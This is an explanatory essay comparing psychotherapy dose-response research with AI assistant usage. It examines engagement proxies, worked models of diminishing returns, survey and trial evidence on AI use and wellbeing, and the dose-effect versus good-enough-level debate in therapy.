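# When More Use of an AI System Means Less Benefit for the User

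## What does it mean for more use to bring less benefit?

People can use a product more without benefiting more. For some kinds of help, benefit rises with use only up to a point, after which further use adds little or takes time from something better. Psychotherapy researchers have studied this pattern since 1986, mostly by plotting patients' improvement against the number of sessions they attended. Companies that make AI assistants now face a similar question, but they usually have detailed records of use and very few of benefit.

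In a hypothetical case, a woman has to tell her manager that a project is going to fail, and she has slept badly for a week because of it. On Monday she asks a chatbot how to begin, on Tuesday she rehearses with it, and on Wednesday, after the meeting, she asks for help with the follow-up email. She sleeps well that night and doesn't open the app again for two months. The three conversations gave her everything she wanted, but a dashboard of daily visits and minutes would show her as a new user who lapsed after three days.

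The amount she used is her *dose*, a word that therapy researchers took from pharmacology. A dose needs a unit, which in therapy is normally one session. *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions* (Payne, Stringer and colleagues, 2025) traces this convention to a 1986 paper by Howard and colleagues. For a chatbot, the unit may be conversations, messages or minutes. The dose can also be the strength of a feature, as in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), where researchers turned a model's relationship-seeking behaviour up or down.

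*Engagement* is the part of use that can be observed. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, measured it by counting each person's active days, sessions, messages and minutes over their first 28 days. It counted at most 120 minutes per session, in case someone had left the app open. None of these counts would distinguish the woman who slept on Wednesday night from someone who gave up on the chatbot in disgust the same evening.

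Engagement becomes a *proxy* when a company records it in place of benefit because it is easier to record, and an *optimisation target* when the company tries to raise it. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in use at Meta. The team trained a classifier to predict, from a conversation and the assistant's reply, whether the user would start a new session within six hours. Under this label, the woman's last conversation counts as a zero because she did not start another session in that time. The team then combined the classifier's scores with a few other features to forecast which versions of an assistant would raise engagement over seven days. Meta uses the forecasts to decide which training checkpoints (saved versions of a model) to test in a live experiment and which standing instructions to promote.

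Li and colleagues acknowledge that "the optimization target is not user welfare" and that a return within six hours does not show whether someone came back because the assistant was useful or because it was not. They leave launch decisions to randomised experiments and human review, but the experiments they describe also measure engagement.

*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a post by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, takes a different view of time spent. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," it says, and its examples of good use include preparing for a tough conversation with one's boss. According to the same post, the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that the product is worth coming back to. These positions are compatible up to a point, because a general assistant can solve one problem in March and an unrelated one in May,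 and a person who never returns may well have found it useless. But daily return is a poor sign of success for someone whose problem lasted three days, and a return rate doesn't show whether the people who left had solved their problem or found the product useless.

### Three claims that sound alike

The phrase "more use, less benefit" can carry at least three meanings, and arguments about AI slide between them.

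- *Diminishing returns*: each extra hour helps less than the hour before. The marginal benefit, meaning the gain from one more hour, shrinks but stays above zero.
- *Harm from extra use*: past some point, further hours leave the person worse off than stopping would have. The marginal benefit is negative.
- *The heavy-user gap*: people who use a product a lot are worse off than people who use it a little.

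Diminishing returns and harm from extra use both concern how the same person would fare with different amounts of use, whereas the heavy-user gap compares different people. Those people chose how much to use the system, and whatever drove that choice may also affect how they are doing. For example, someone in distress has more reason to open a chatbot. If distress drives use, the gap will appear even when every hour of use helps. Researchers call this a *selection effect*.

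This problem is well known in drug research. Payne and colleagues point out that in trials where doctors adjust the dose to the patient, the people who need high doses tend to improve less. A careless reader would conclude that the drug does damage. Selection can also hide harm, because if healthy and prosperous people adopt a product first, its heavy users may look fine while it harms them.

### Four shapes of curve

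A dose-response curve plots benefit or harm against dose. Four shapes cover most of the disagreements.

Several of the statistical methods that Payne and colleagues reviewed assume a straight-line relationship, in which each therapy session adds as much benefit as the last. Few people would defend that assumption for a long course of therapy. The methods use random assignment to correct for people choosing their own number of sessions, and a single comparison between a treated and an untreated group gives enough information to estimate one slope, but not how that slope changes as sessions accumulate.

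A threshold curve stays flat until the dose reaches some minimum, then rises. *Dose response*, an entry in an online glossary of therapy research, notes that most drugs do nothing if the patient takes too little. Where a threshold exists, people who stop before reaching it get no benefit, so a product team that nudges them to continue may be helping them.

A plateau curve climbs steeply and then levels off. The 1986 therapy model has roughly this form, with improvement following the logarithm of the number of sessions, so that going from one session to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. Strictly speaking a logarithm never goes flat. Somebody has to decide when the next gain is too small to bother with. (A rival model from 1996 holds that patients leave once they have improved enough, which would bend the curve for a quite different reason.)

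An inverted U curve rises, peaks and then falls. Drugs that heal at one dose and poison at a higher one follow this curve, and pharmacologists call the range of safe, effective doses the therapeutic window. Claims to have found an inverted U in data on people need some care. Payne and colleagues review some methods that can handle a curve and a control group together, but researchers have so far demonstrated these only with quadratic curves. A quadratic curve that bends downwards must eventually fall, so one fitted to data that only level off will still show a decline at some point.

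### A plateau with a price on time

A plateau turns into an inverted U as soon as the user's time is worth something. Suppose that *u* hours with an assistant in a week bring a gross benefit of 10(1 − e^(−0.5u)), in arbitrary units. This quantity climbs towards 10 and never declines. Suppose also that each hour displaces something worth 0.5, perhaps sleep or a phone call to a friend. The net benefit is then

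N(u) = 10(1 − e^(−0.5u)) − 0.5u

The marginal gross benefit is 5e^(−0.5u), which starts at 5 and shrinks as use increases. The user does best by stopping when this falls to 0.5, the value of what the next hour displaces. That happens when e^(−0.5u) = 0.1, or u = 2 ln 10, about 4.6 hours.

| Hours of use | Gross benefit | Value displaced | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
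| 4.6 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Between 4.6 and 12 hours of use a week, the gross benefit still rises by about 1, while the net benefit falls from about 6.7 to about 4.0. A user asked "did this help?" after each of those hours could truthfully say yes every time. By 20 hours, the net benefit of the week's use has fallen to zero, even though nothing about the assistant is toxic. Diminishing returns and a constant value on the user's time are enough to make extra use harmful.

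The best amount of use also depends on what the user would otherwise do with the time. If *c* is the value of each hour the tool displaces, net benefit peaks at 2 ln(5/c) hours of use. That is 7.8 hours for someone whose free evenings are worth 0.1 an hour, and 1.8 hours for someone whose time is worth 2. For someone whose hours are worth 5 or more, the best amount is zero.

The same arithmetic can leave heavier users with lower wellbeing than lighter users even when the assistant harms no one. Suppose one person has a wellbeing of 50 without the assistant and a full life (c = 0.5), and another has a wellbeing of 40 and empty evenings (c = 0.1). Each uses the assistant for exactly the time that suits them best. The busy person uses it for 4.6 hours and ends at 56.7, while the lonely person uses it for 7.8 hours and ends at 49. In a survey, the heavier user would score almost 8 points lower,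 although that person gained more from the assistant (9.0 against 6.7) and would be worse off using it less.

### What a survey can and cannot show

Real surveys look much like this. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025 and scored their depression on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often a person has had each of nine symptoms over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so totals range from 0 to 27, and higher is worse. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, who tested the scale on 6,000 clinic patients, set the thresholds at 5 for mild depression, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and 20 for severe.

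After adjustment for age, income, education and similar characteristics, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The margins of error overlap, so the survey provides no evidence that the heaviest users fare worse than daily users.

Researchers divide a difference like this by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, to get an *effect size* that can be compared with results on other scales. Before any adjustment, people who used AI at least daily averaged 7.4 and everyone else 6.3. The standard deviation was 6.7, so the effect size is about 0.16. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen daily user would score above a randomly chosen other person about 55 times in 100, so the difference, though real across a population, is a very weak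 guide to any one person's score.

Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with AI use worsening depression, depression increasing AI use, or neither. Of the three purposes they asked about (personal, work and school), only personal use was associated with higher scores. Other recent work also suggests that the amount of use may be the wrong thing to focus on. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) found that frequency of use predicted later problems, but what people sought from the system mattered more. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that, among about 2,000 users of its assistant Claude, wellbeing tended to track how people approached AI more closely than how much they used it. Anthropic has an interest in that result, though it agrees with the independent work.

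Random assignment is the standard solution. If chance decides how much each person uses an AI system, the groups start out alike on average, in distress and in everything nobody measured, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the difference in use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocking AI assistants for fourteen days in one group of ChatGPT users and for one day in the other, with 625 participants in total. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, which also met more people in person. Some participants described asking friends and colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the AI. This is the kind of displacement described in the worked example, though here most people were using the assistant for productivity, not company. The effect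 on loneliness was small, and the trial found no significant change in mood or broader psychological wellbeing.

Even this result does not establish the effect of one more hour of use. The trial compared nearly a whole habit with its absence, so it measured an average effect across all the hours and gives little information about the last one. Participants' usual daily time with AI made no difference to how much their loneliness fell. Measuring how the effect changes as use increases would take a trial that assigned people to several different amounts of use. Payne and colleagues call that design the gold standard but add that trials of psychological treatment do not usually use it. Some trials described as randomised do not randomise the amount of use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a four-week chatbot trial that randomised the style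 and topic of conversation but let people decide how much to talk. The heavier users did worse, but because they chose how much to talk, that finding has the same weakness as one from a survey.

### Why compare an assistant with therapy?

Therapy is a useful comparison because it is meant to become unnecessary. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *6 strategies for ethical termination of psychotherapy* describes reaching the agreed goals as the most desired reason for ending. Standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) requires psychologists to end therapy once the client clearly no longer needs it or is unlikely to benefit, as quoted by The Trust, an insurer of psychologists. Private therapists earn money from every extra session, much as a company may from every extra visit, so they face a similar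 temptation to encourage more use than the client needs. Therapy researchers have also recorded symptoms alongside sessions for decades, which hardly anyone has done for chatbots.

Therapy and AI assistants still differ in large ways. Therapy happens by appointment, which limits how much of it a person gets, while an assistant is available all night. Somebody pays for each therapy session and has reason to ask whether the next one is worth it, but another hour with a chatbot often costs the user no extra money. A therapist can notice that the work is finished and say so. Most importantly, therapy usually starts from a defined problem that a scale such as the PHQ-9 can track. General assistants are mostly used for other things. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

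Some therapists dislike the dose metaphor even for therapy. A drug is the same substance in every tablet, while sessions differ from week to week and from person to person, and Payne and colleagues concede that a count of sessions may miss whatever does the healing. *Dose response* describes patients who had found several short therapies helpful but now needed something different. It compares offering them the same again to repeating an antibiotic that has not cleared the infection. For such patients, the kind of help matters much more than the amount.

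The glossary entry also explains that health services care about plateaus because a session that adds nothing for one patient could go to someone on the waiting list. A chatbot has no waiting list, so the case for stopping at a plateau rests almost entirely on what the user's time is worth, which few therapy studies have measured. The comparison with therapy is therefore closest for a chatbot that treats a defined complaint such as depression, and looser for a general assistant, whose users keep bringing new problems. It is weakest for AI companions, the chatbots people use mainly for friendship or romance, since someone who wants company may have no goal that, once met, would be a reason to stop.

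## How quickly do people improve in psychotherapy?

In 1986, Howard, Kopta, Krause and Orlinsky pooled data on 2,431 patients from 15 studies to estimate how many sessions most patients need before they improve. Treating each session as one unit of dose, they found that about half of patients had improved by session 8 and about three quarters by session 26. In *The dose—effect relationship in psychotherapy* (2003), Kopta called this the flagship study of how much therapy is enough. Much of the later research has refined or disputed its dose-effect curve.

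### The 1986 curve

The researchers fitted a curve of this form:

P(n) = Φ(a + b ln n)

Here P(n) is the share of patients who have improved by session n. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, ln n, each doubling of sessions adds the same amount inside the brackets. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which converts any number into a share between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. The constant a determines the share of patients who have improved after one session, and b determines how fast that share rises with more sessions. This is a probit model, and it fits the assumption that each patient needs a particular number of sessions to improve, a handful for some and dozens for others.

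The two headline figures are enough to draw an illustrative curve. If half of patients have improved by session 8, then a + b ln 8 = 0. If three quarters have improved by session 26, then a + b ln 26 ≈ 0.67, because Φ(0.67) is about 0.75. Solving these gives b ≈ 0.57 and a ≈ −1.19.

| Session | Share improved | Points gained per session since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | |
| 4 | 35% | 7.6 |
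| 8 | 50% | 3.9 |
| 16 | 65% | 1.9 |
| 26 | 75% | 1.0 |
| 52 | 86% | 0.4 |

Between sessions 1 and 8, each extra session adds about 5.5 percentage points on average, and after session 26 it adds about 0.4. The real data started higher than the illustrative curve. *Dose-Effect Relationship in Routine Outpatient Psychotherapy* (Stulz, Lutz and colleagues, 2013) gives Howard's figures as 30% after two sessions and 41% after four, compared with 21% and 35% on the curve. A curve fitted to all four points the paper lists has b ≈ 0.47 and comes within about a percentage point of each, but flattens in much the same way.

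The right-hand column describes the whole group, including everyone who has already improved, so it understates the odds for a patient who is still unwell. On the illustrative curve, such a patient's chance of improving at the next session averages about 8% up to session 8 and about 2% between sessions 26 and 52. That is nearly a fourfold fall, compared with a thirteenfold fall for the whole group. The 2%, rather than the 0.4, is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to continue after session 26.

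The formula is also optimistic because it climbs towards 100%, which assumes that everybody would improve given enough sessions. That is hard to reconcile with the response rates that later researchers found. Howard and colleagues suggested 26 sessions as a rational limit because each further session added so little benefit, but they did not claim that 26 sessions brought the maximum benefit.

### Slower progress in ordinary clinics

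In 2002, Hansen, Lambert and Forman objected that the 1986 data behind these estimates did not come from routine care, according to *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?* (De Geest and Meganck, 2019). They found that patients in routine care attended about five sessions on average and only 20% improved. The illustrative curve gives 39% at session 5. Part of the gap may arise because an average of five can include many people who came only once or twice. Hansen and colleagues concluded that any limit would have to be well above 20 sessions for more than half of patients to make a clinically significant gain.

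Some of the disagreement is about what counts as "improved". Howard's team counted any measurable improvement. Most later researchers use some version of a stricter test that Jacobson and Truax proposed in 1991. An improvement is *reliable* if it is too large for measurement error to explain. It is *clinically significant* if the score also moves from the range typical of patients into the range typical of everyone else. On the PHQ-9, clinically significant improvement can mean a drop of at least 6 points to a score below 10. By that standard, a drop from 22 to 14 is reliable but not clinically significant, and a score of 14 still indicates moderate depression.

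The stricter test makes therapy look much slower. When Lambert and colleagues applied it in 2001, it took 21 sessions for half of patients to pass and 35 sessions for 70% to pass. Stulz and colleagues applied both tests to 6,331 clients, nearly all at college counselling centres. By the end of therapy, 62.6% had improved reliably, but only 42.0% had also crossed the clinical cut-off.

Feaster, Newman and Rice raised a more basic objection, which De Geest and Meganck also describe. They argued that dose studies had confused whether different kinds of patient need different amounts of therapy with whether similar patients would fare differently if given different amounts. Selection effects make records of routine care a poor guide to how much an additional session helps.

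### From 4 sessions to 26

Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett (2019), in *The dose-response effect in routinely delivered psychological therapies*, reviewed 26 studies of therapy in ordinary services. With few exceptions, the studies showed a curve with diminishing gains. The reviewers put the optimal dose somewhere between 4 and 26 sessions, or 4 to 6 for guided self-help. (One study had arrived at 54, but it followed a single therapist, two thirds of whose patients also had personality disorders.)

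A range of 4 to 26 sessions is not much use as advice, and part of the spread comes from different definitions of the optimal dose. Some researchers defined it as the session by which half of patients had improved, and others as the point after which further gains became small. Snell and colleagues applied both definitions to the same patients and got 16 sessions by the first and 8 to 12 by the second. The speed of recovery also depends on the kind of problem. In a 1994 study by Kopta and colleagues, half of patients had recovered from acute symptoms after 5 sessions and from chronic symptoms after 14, but fewer than half had recovered from long-standing character problems within 52.

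Erekson and colleagues found that patients who came fortnightly needed more sessions to reach the same result as patients who came weekly. Some groups showed no curve relating improvement to the amount of treatment. Patients with intellectual disabilities did about equally well after 8, 16 or 24 weeks of psychodynamic therapy, and length of treatment had no typical relationship with outcome in a clinic for eating disorders.

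Patients can also improve again after a plateau. Owen and colleagues sorted 10,854 patients by how their scores changed over time. Three quarters of them improved until about session 5, stalled until about session 11, and then began to improve again. A service that ended therapy at the first sign of a plateau would have discharged these patients before their second period of improvement.

These 26 studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Robinson and colleagues judged that only 5 had adequately adjusted for other differences between patients. More than half of the 26 took place in university clinics, where trainees often provide the therapy. Many clinics also capped the number of sessions, which limited how much late improvement researchers could observe.

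A far larger data set comes from England's National Health Service. In *Dose-response patterns in low and high intensity cognitive behavioral therapy*, Robinson, Kellett and Delgadillo (2020) analysed the records of about 102,000 patients with depression or anxiety who had received cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. Low-intensity CBT is guided self-help, with support sessions of about 35 minutes. High-intensity CBT is 50- to 60-minute sessions with a psychotherapist. The researchers counted patients as responders if they met the strict test at their final session.

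| | Low-intensity CBT | High-intensity CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Half of responders had improved by | session 4 | session 5 |
| 75% of responders had improved by | session 5 | session 8 |
| 95% of responders had improved by | session 7 | session 14 |
| Share of patients who responded (PHQ-9) | 25.3% | 38.6% |

The bottom row matters as much as the rest because most patients never met the test. As a result, 95% of responders is only about 24% of everyone in low-intensity treatment and 37% of everyone in high-intensity treatment. In the extreme case, post-traumatic stress disorder, only 4.8% of patients responded to low-intensity CBT, compared with 25.2% of patients with depression. Yet for both diagnoses, half of the responders had improved by session 4 and 95% by session 7. A therapist can use this timetable to learn when improvement usually appears in patients who improve, but not how likely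 a patient is to improve.

The length of treatment also affects when improvement appears in the records. Low-intensity CBT usually stops at 8 sessions and high-intensity CBT at 20, which left little time to record late improvement.

Patients who tried low-intensity CBT before moving on to high-intensity CBT responded to the second treatment about as often as people who had gone straight to it (38.5% against 38.6%). They also attended slightly more sessions of it, 8.8 on average against 8.1. The earlier sessions apparently did not add to the benefit of the later ones. But services moved people up because the lighter treatment had not worked, so these patients may have been harder to treat, and that could hide a benefit from the earlier sessions.

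### A year of therapy for depression

Most of this evidence ends after a few months. *Patient and course of care factors impacting time to response and remission* (Forand, Nettiksimmons and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,161 adults for up to a year or 48 sessions. All scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 questionnaire when they started remote therapy with Two Chairs, an American company. The company sent them the questionnaire before every session, and they completed it 95% of the time. *Response* meant a fall of at least half from the starting score, and *remission* meant a score below 5.

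67.9% of patients responded at least once and 45.6% reached remission at least once. Among patients who reached each outcome, the median was session 6 for response and session 8 for remission. Of the patients who responded, 81.9% had first done so by session 12 and 96.0% by session 24, or about 56% and 65% of everyone who started.

| By session | Had responded at least once | Had reached remission at least once |
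|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 32% |
| 24 | 65% | 42% |
| 48 | 68% | 46% |

The share of patients who had responded rose by 56 percentage points over the first twelve sessions, by about 10 over the next twelve and by about 3 over the final twenty-four. These figures count anyone who met the response criterion in even one week. Only 66% of those patients, or about 45% of all patients, still met it at their last recorded session.

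People who began with severe depression were nearly as likely to halve their score as people who began with moderate depression (64.9% vs. 68.6%), but far less likely to reach remission (27.9% vs. 53.0%). For example, someone who halves a score of 24 still scores 12, which is moderate depression.

No single characteristic made much difference to how quickly patients responded, but together they made a large difference. Forand and colleagues used their statistical model to estimate the chance that three hypothetical patients would respond within 12 sessions. The chance was 81% for a patient with moderate depression, mild anxiety, excellent health and a single diagnosis of adjustment disorder (a reaction to a stressful event). It was 57% for the most typical patient, and 47% for a patient with severe depression and anxiety, suicidal thoughts, chronic pain and at least three diagnoses.

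After 24 sessions, 778 people were still attending but had never responded. A company that judged itself by attendance would count them among its most engaged patients. The only useful predictors of who would respond later were how severe their symptoms still were, how far those symptoms had already fallen, and how much they changed from week to week. Nothing recorded at the start helped. Forand and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people whose symptoms shift at all are still capable of responding. The link with week-to-week change may instead be due to chance, because a score that varies more is more likely to cross any given threshold, and the researchers counted the first crossing as a response.

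The published totals imply that around 190 people first responded after session 24, about a quarter of the 778 who had attended 24 sessions without responding. (The paper gives 778 as 7.7% of the sample, but it is 10.9%. If the percentage is the correct figure, the share is closer to a third.) These later responses, in the second half of the year, added under 3 points to the overall response rate. Forand and colleagues recommend that therapists reconsider the treatment plan after 24 sessions without a response, and favour a change of approach for people whose scores have stayed high and flat.

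Forand and other members of the team work for Two Chairs, which has an interest in reporting a high response rate, though the advice to rethink treatment at session 24 wouldn't obviously help the company sell more sessions. The bigger problem is that the study had no control group, so we can't tell how many of these people would have recovered without therapy.

### Early response and sudden gains

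Researchers have noticed since at least 1981 that much of the change in therapy comes in the first month. That year, Rush and colleagues reported that patients receiving CBT for depression had made 60% of their total improvement by week four. A large improvement this soon is called *early response*. Most studies measure it at about the fourth week, and some as late as the eighth.

*Early response to psychological therapy as a predictor of depression and anxiety* (Beard and Delgadillo, 2019) reviewed 25 studies with 11,091 patients, 47.9% of whom responded early. In the 15 studies that gave enough detail to combine, early responders ended treatment 0.87 standard deviations better off than other patients. If scores follow a bell curve, the average early responder ended treatment better off than about four in five of the other patients. The difference was larger on measures of anxiety (1.37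 standard deviations) than on measures of depression (0.76).

These effect sizes are probably somewhat too high, because Beard and Delgadillo chose the largest effect when a study had several outcome measures. The comparison is also partly circular, since early improvement is part of the final result. Suppose one patient's PHQ-9 score falls from 18 to 9 in the first month and then stays there, while another's remains at 18 for two months and then falls to 12. The early responder finishes with the better score, despite not improving after the first month. Early response is therefore a good predictor of how someone will finish, but a poor one of how much they would gain by continuing.

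Some patients improve in a single jump, which Tang and DeRubeis named a *sudden gain* in 1999. Their criteria require a drop in symptoms between two consecutive sessions that is large in absolute terms, at least a quarter of the previous score, and large relative to the patient's usual fluctuations. To check the last condition, researchers compare the three sessions before the jump with the three after it. *Sudden gains in face-to-face and internet-based cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* cites a meta-analysis of 50 studies in which about 35% of patients had a sudden gain, with a range of 14% to 62% across studies. *Therapy Processes Associated With Sudden Gains in Cognitive Therapy for Depression* reports a figure of about 40% for depression. Both papers report that patients with sudden gains did better at the end of treatment and afterwards.

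These jumps complicate the smooth curves. If a third of patients improve abruptly but at different sessions, their average score will still change gradually, and that average will describe hardly any of them. Some jumps also don't last. In *Sudden gains in modular CBT for mental health disorders*, a study of children and young people with epilepsy, 45% had a sudden gain in progress towards their own goals, and 23% of those later lost it. Of the sudden improvements in disruptive behaviour, 58% reversed, so an app that declared success after one very good week would often be wrong.

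Nobody can yet predict who will have a sudden gain. *Cognitive Processes Associated With Sudden Gains in Cognitive Therapy* examined two groups of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. In one group, older patients and those without major depression were more likely to have a sudden gain, but neither pattern appeared in the other group. In *Sudden gains and early response in routine outpatient psychotherapy*, Claus, Raulfs and colleagues (2026) plan to follow 300 patients in Germany and, when one has a sudden gain, to telephone within ten working days and ask what the patient thinks caused it. In earlier research, patients credited causes such as trying out new behaviour, a change in their beliefs and doing more leisure activities, some of which happen outside therapy sessions.

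### What else could bend the curve?

Depression often lifts without treatment, and natural recovery alone can produce a curve much like Howard's. If, for illustration, 5% of the people who are still depressed recover each week with or without therapy, 34% of the original group will have recovered after 8 weeks and 74% after 26 weeks. The second figure almost matches Howard's three quarters, even though therapy has no effect in this example. The curve flattens because fewer people remain to recover, while each remaining person's weekly chance of recovery stays the same.

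Therapy adds something to natural recovery. Robinson, Kellett and Delgadillo cite meta-analyses of controlled trials of CBT for depression in which about one extra patient responded for every 2.6 treated. But those trials mostly compare groups at a fixed endpoint, so they don't show how much therapy contributed to the rapid improvement in the first few sessions.

*Regression to the mean* probably inflates the improvement measured in early sessions in particular. People tend to seek help when they feel worst. Someone whose PHQ-9 score varies between 8 and 14 is more likely to book an appointment at 14 than at 8, and will probably score lower a month later with or without a therapist. A study that admits only people who score 10 or more also selects for these bad weeks. Researchers can reduce the problem by discarding any change between the first assessment and the first session, as the English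 CBT study did. Two studies in Beard and Delgadillo's review made a similar correction, and early response still predicted the outcome. But one study in the same review found that early response also predicted the outcome in a placebo group, so the pattern can't depend entirely on anything specific to therapy.

People can also pass the test at different times because they started with different levels of severity. Under the strict PHQ-9 test, a person who starts at 12 must lose 6 points and a person who starts at 22 must lose 13. If both improve by one point per session, the first passes at session 6 and the second at session 13. A researcher who recorded only when each person passed would see a fast responder and a slow one, although therapy was helping both at the same rate. In Forand's sample, 57% of patients began in the moderate range, and a group weighted towards milder cases will cross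 a fixed cutoff mostly in the early sessions.

Patients also decide for themselves when to leave. In Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett's review, all six studies that tested whether people who attended for different lengths of time improved at different speeds found that they did, and those who attended the fewest sessions generally improved fastest. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Good-Enough Level (GEL) Literature* likewise concludes that people improve at different rates, though mostly within predictable limits. If people who improve quickly leave early, the patients who remain at session 20 are mostly those who improve slowly, and their slow progress is weak evidence that a twentieth session would have done little for the people who left.

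## Does therapy stop helping, or do people leave once they are well enough?

Two explanations of the plateau have competed since the 1990s. The *dose-effect* account, which goes back to Howard's 1986 curve, is that each session causes improvement, but a little less than the one before. The *good-enough-level* account, which Barkham and colleagues proposed in 1996, is that people improve at different speeds and stop coming once they are satisfied. The length of therapy is then a result of progress, because client and therapist keep adjusting it to how things are going, a process researchers call *responsive regulation*.

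If the dose-effect account is right, someone who is still unwell at session 12 and deciding whether to stop should expect little from session 13. If the good-enough-level account is right, that person may just be improving slowly, and session 13 could help as much as session 3 did.

### Three clients who never slow down

Suppose three clients each want 12 points of improvement on some scale. One gains 3 points a session, another 1.5 and the third 0.75. They leave satisfied after 4, 8 and 16 sessions.

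| Sessions | Clients still attending | Their average gain per session | Average total gain of all three by the end of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 1.75 | 7 |
| 5 to 8 | 2 | 1.125 | 10 |
| 9 to 16 | 1 | 0.75 | 12 |

The average gain per session falls by more than half, and the total in the last column climbs steeply and then flattens, much like the 1986 curve. The average falls only because the clients who improve faster leave, not because any client's improvement slows.

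All three clients finish 12 points better, so the number of sessions also has no relation to the final outcome. A researcher who compared only the totals might conclude that the slow client's extra twelve sessions achieved nothing, even though each one helped.

A manager looking at the last column might cap therapy at 8 sessions, by which time clients have gained an average of 10 of their 12 points. The cap would save 8 of the 28 sessions, but the slow client would leave with 6 points instead of 12. The other clients would be unaffected.

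### Recovery after short and long therapy

Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006), in *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, looked for this pattern among 1,472 clients in British primary care. All had started above the clinical cut-off and had agreed with their therapist when to finish. Among clients who attended one session, 88% recovered, compared with 62% of those who attended twelve. (Recovery in these studies means passing the strict Jacobson and Truax test.)

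Stiles, Barkham and Wheeler (2015), in *Duration of psychological therapy*, found a milder version of the same pattern in 26,430 British patients, again counting only those whose therapy ended by agreement. Of the patients who attended three sessions, 68% recovered, compared with 53% of those who attended twenty. But both groups improved by about 10 points on a 40-point distress scale. The twenty-session patients had started about 2.5 points higher, so the same improvement left more of them above the cut-off for recovery.

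The same data include 28 people who attended no sessions. They had returned to the service, perhaps after a wait, and agreed with a therapist that they no longer needed treatment. Nineteen of them (68%) had recovered, the same rate as among people who attended three sessions. Recovery rates grouped by length of therapy evidently reflect when people stop much more than what the sessions did.

Some patients in these figures probably ran out of sessions before they were well enough. Many of the services normally offered six sessions, and about a fifth of the patients attended exactly six. Their recovery rate was 58%, lower than for patients who attended five sessions (64%) or seven (61%).

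Among American students in counselling, by contrast, *Rates of Change in Naturalistic Psychotherapy* (Baldwin, Berkeljon and colleagues, 2009) found that recovery became slightly more common up to about session 8 and then levelled off. In another such study, Stulz and colleagues found that recovery increased strongly with length of therapy. Both studies included people who had dropped out.

The table shows the correlation between the number of sessions and recovery in each study, including an earlier British one by Stiles and colleagues (2008). Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative correlation means recovery was less common in longer therapy.

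| Study | Endings included | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Barkham and colleagues, 2006 | Agreed only | −0.91 |
| Stiles and colleagues, 2008 | Agreed only | −0.75 |
| Stiles and colleagues, 2015 | Agreed only | −0.58 |
| Baldwin and colleagues, 2009 | All | 0.30 |
| Stulz and colleagues, 2013 | All | 0.71 |

Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham pooled these results in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Good-Enough Level (GEL) Literature*. The combined correlation was −0.24, with a margin of error from −0.70 to 0.36, so the true correlation could be negative or positive. When they split the results by type of ending, the correlation was −0.63 for agreed endings and 0.47 for all endings.

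Adding one more imaginary client can produce this kind of reversal. Suppose a fourth person gains 1.5 points a session but moves to another city after two sessions, having improved by 3 points. The correlation between sessions and improvement across the four clients is now about 0.59, although therapy works as it did before. Bone and colleagues explain the conflict similarly. Studies that include dropouts count people who left early without improving, which makes longer therapy look better.

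That explanation is plausible, but the three studies of agreed endings were British and the other two were American, so differences between the health systems could also be responsible. Barkham proposed the good-enough-level model and worked on three of the studies and the review, so more tests by other groups would be useful.

These correlations are also misleadingly large, because most of them compare group averages, which smooth out differences between individuals. In the 2008 study, starting severity and number of sessions correlated at 0.16 across individual patients and 0.93 across group averages. When Nielsen and colleagues related sessions to improvement in 17,490 individual clients, their best curve explained 0.4% of the variation.

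### Do individuals slow down too?

The evidence on how fast people improve is more consistent. All nine studies in the review that compared rates of change found faster improvement among people who had fewer sessions, at least on overall scores. Five studies compared a model that gave everyone the same improvement curve with one that let the curve depend on total sessions, and the second fitted better in all five. Gottfredson and colleagues reanalysed Baldwin's data to account for the link between recovering quickly and leaving early. They estimated that the usual methods understate the rate of improvement by about 6.5%.

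So people do improve at different speeds, and the speed is related to when they leave. This doesn't mean that each person improves at a steady rate, like the three imaginary clients, and the good-enough-level model doesn't strictly require that. Stulz and colleagues divided their clients into 14 groups by length of therapy, from 3 sessions to 26 or more, and plotted each group's progress separately. A flattening curve fitted better than a straight line in every group.

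This is good evidence that progress really slows, because fast improvers leaving early can't flatten a curve for people who all left at the same session. If anything, the method should make the last part of the curve steeper, because people who leave when they feel well enough will tend to leave after a good week.

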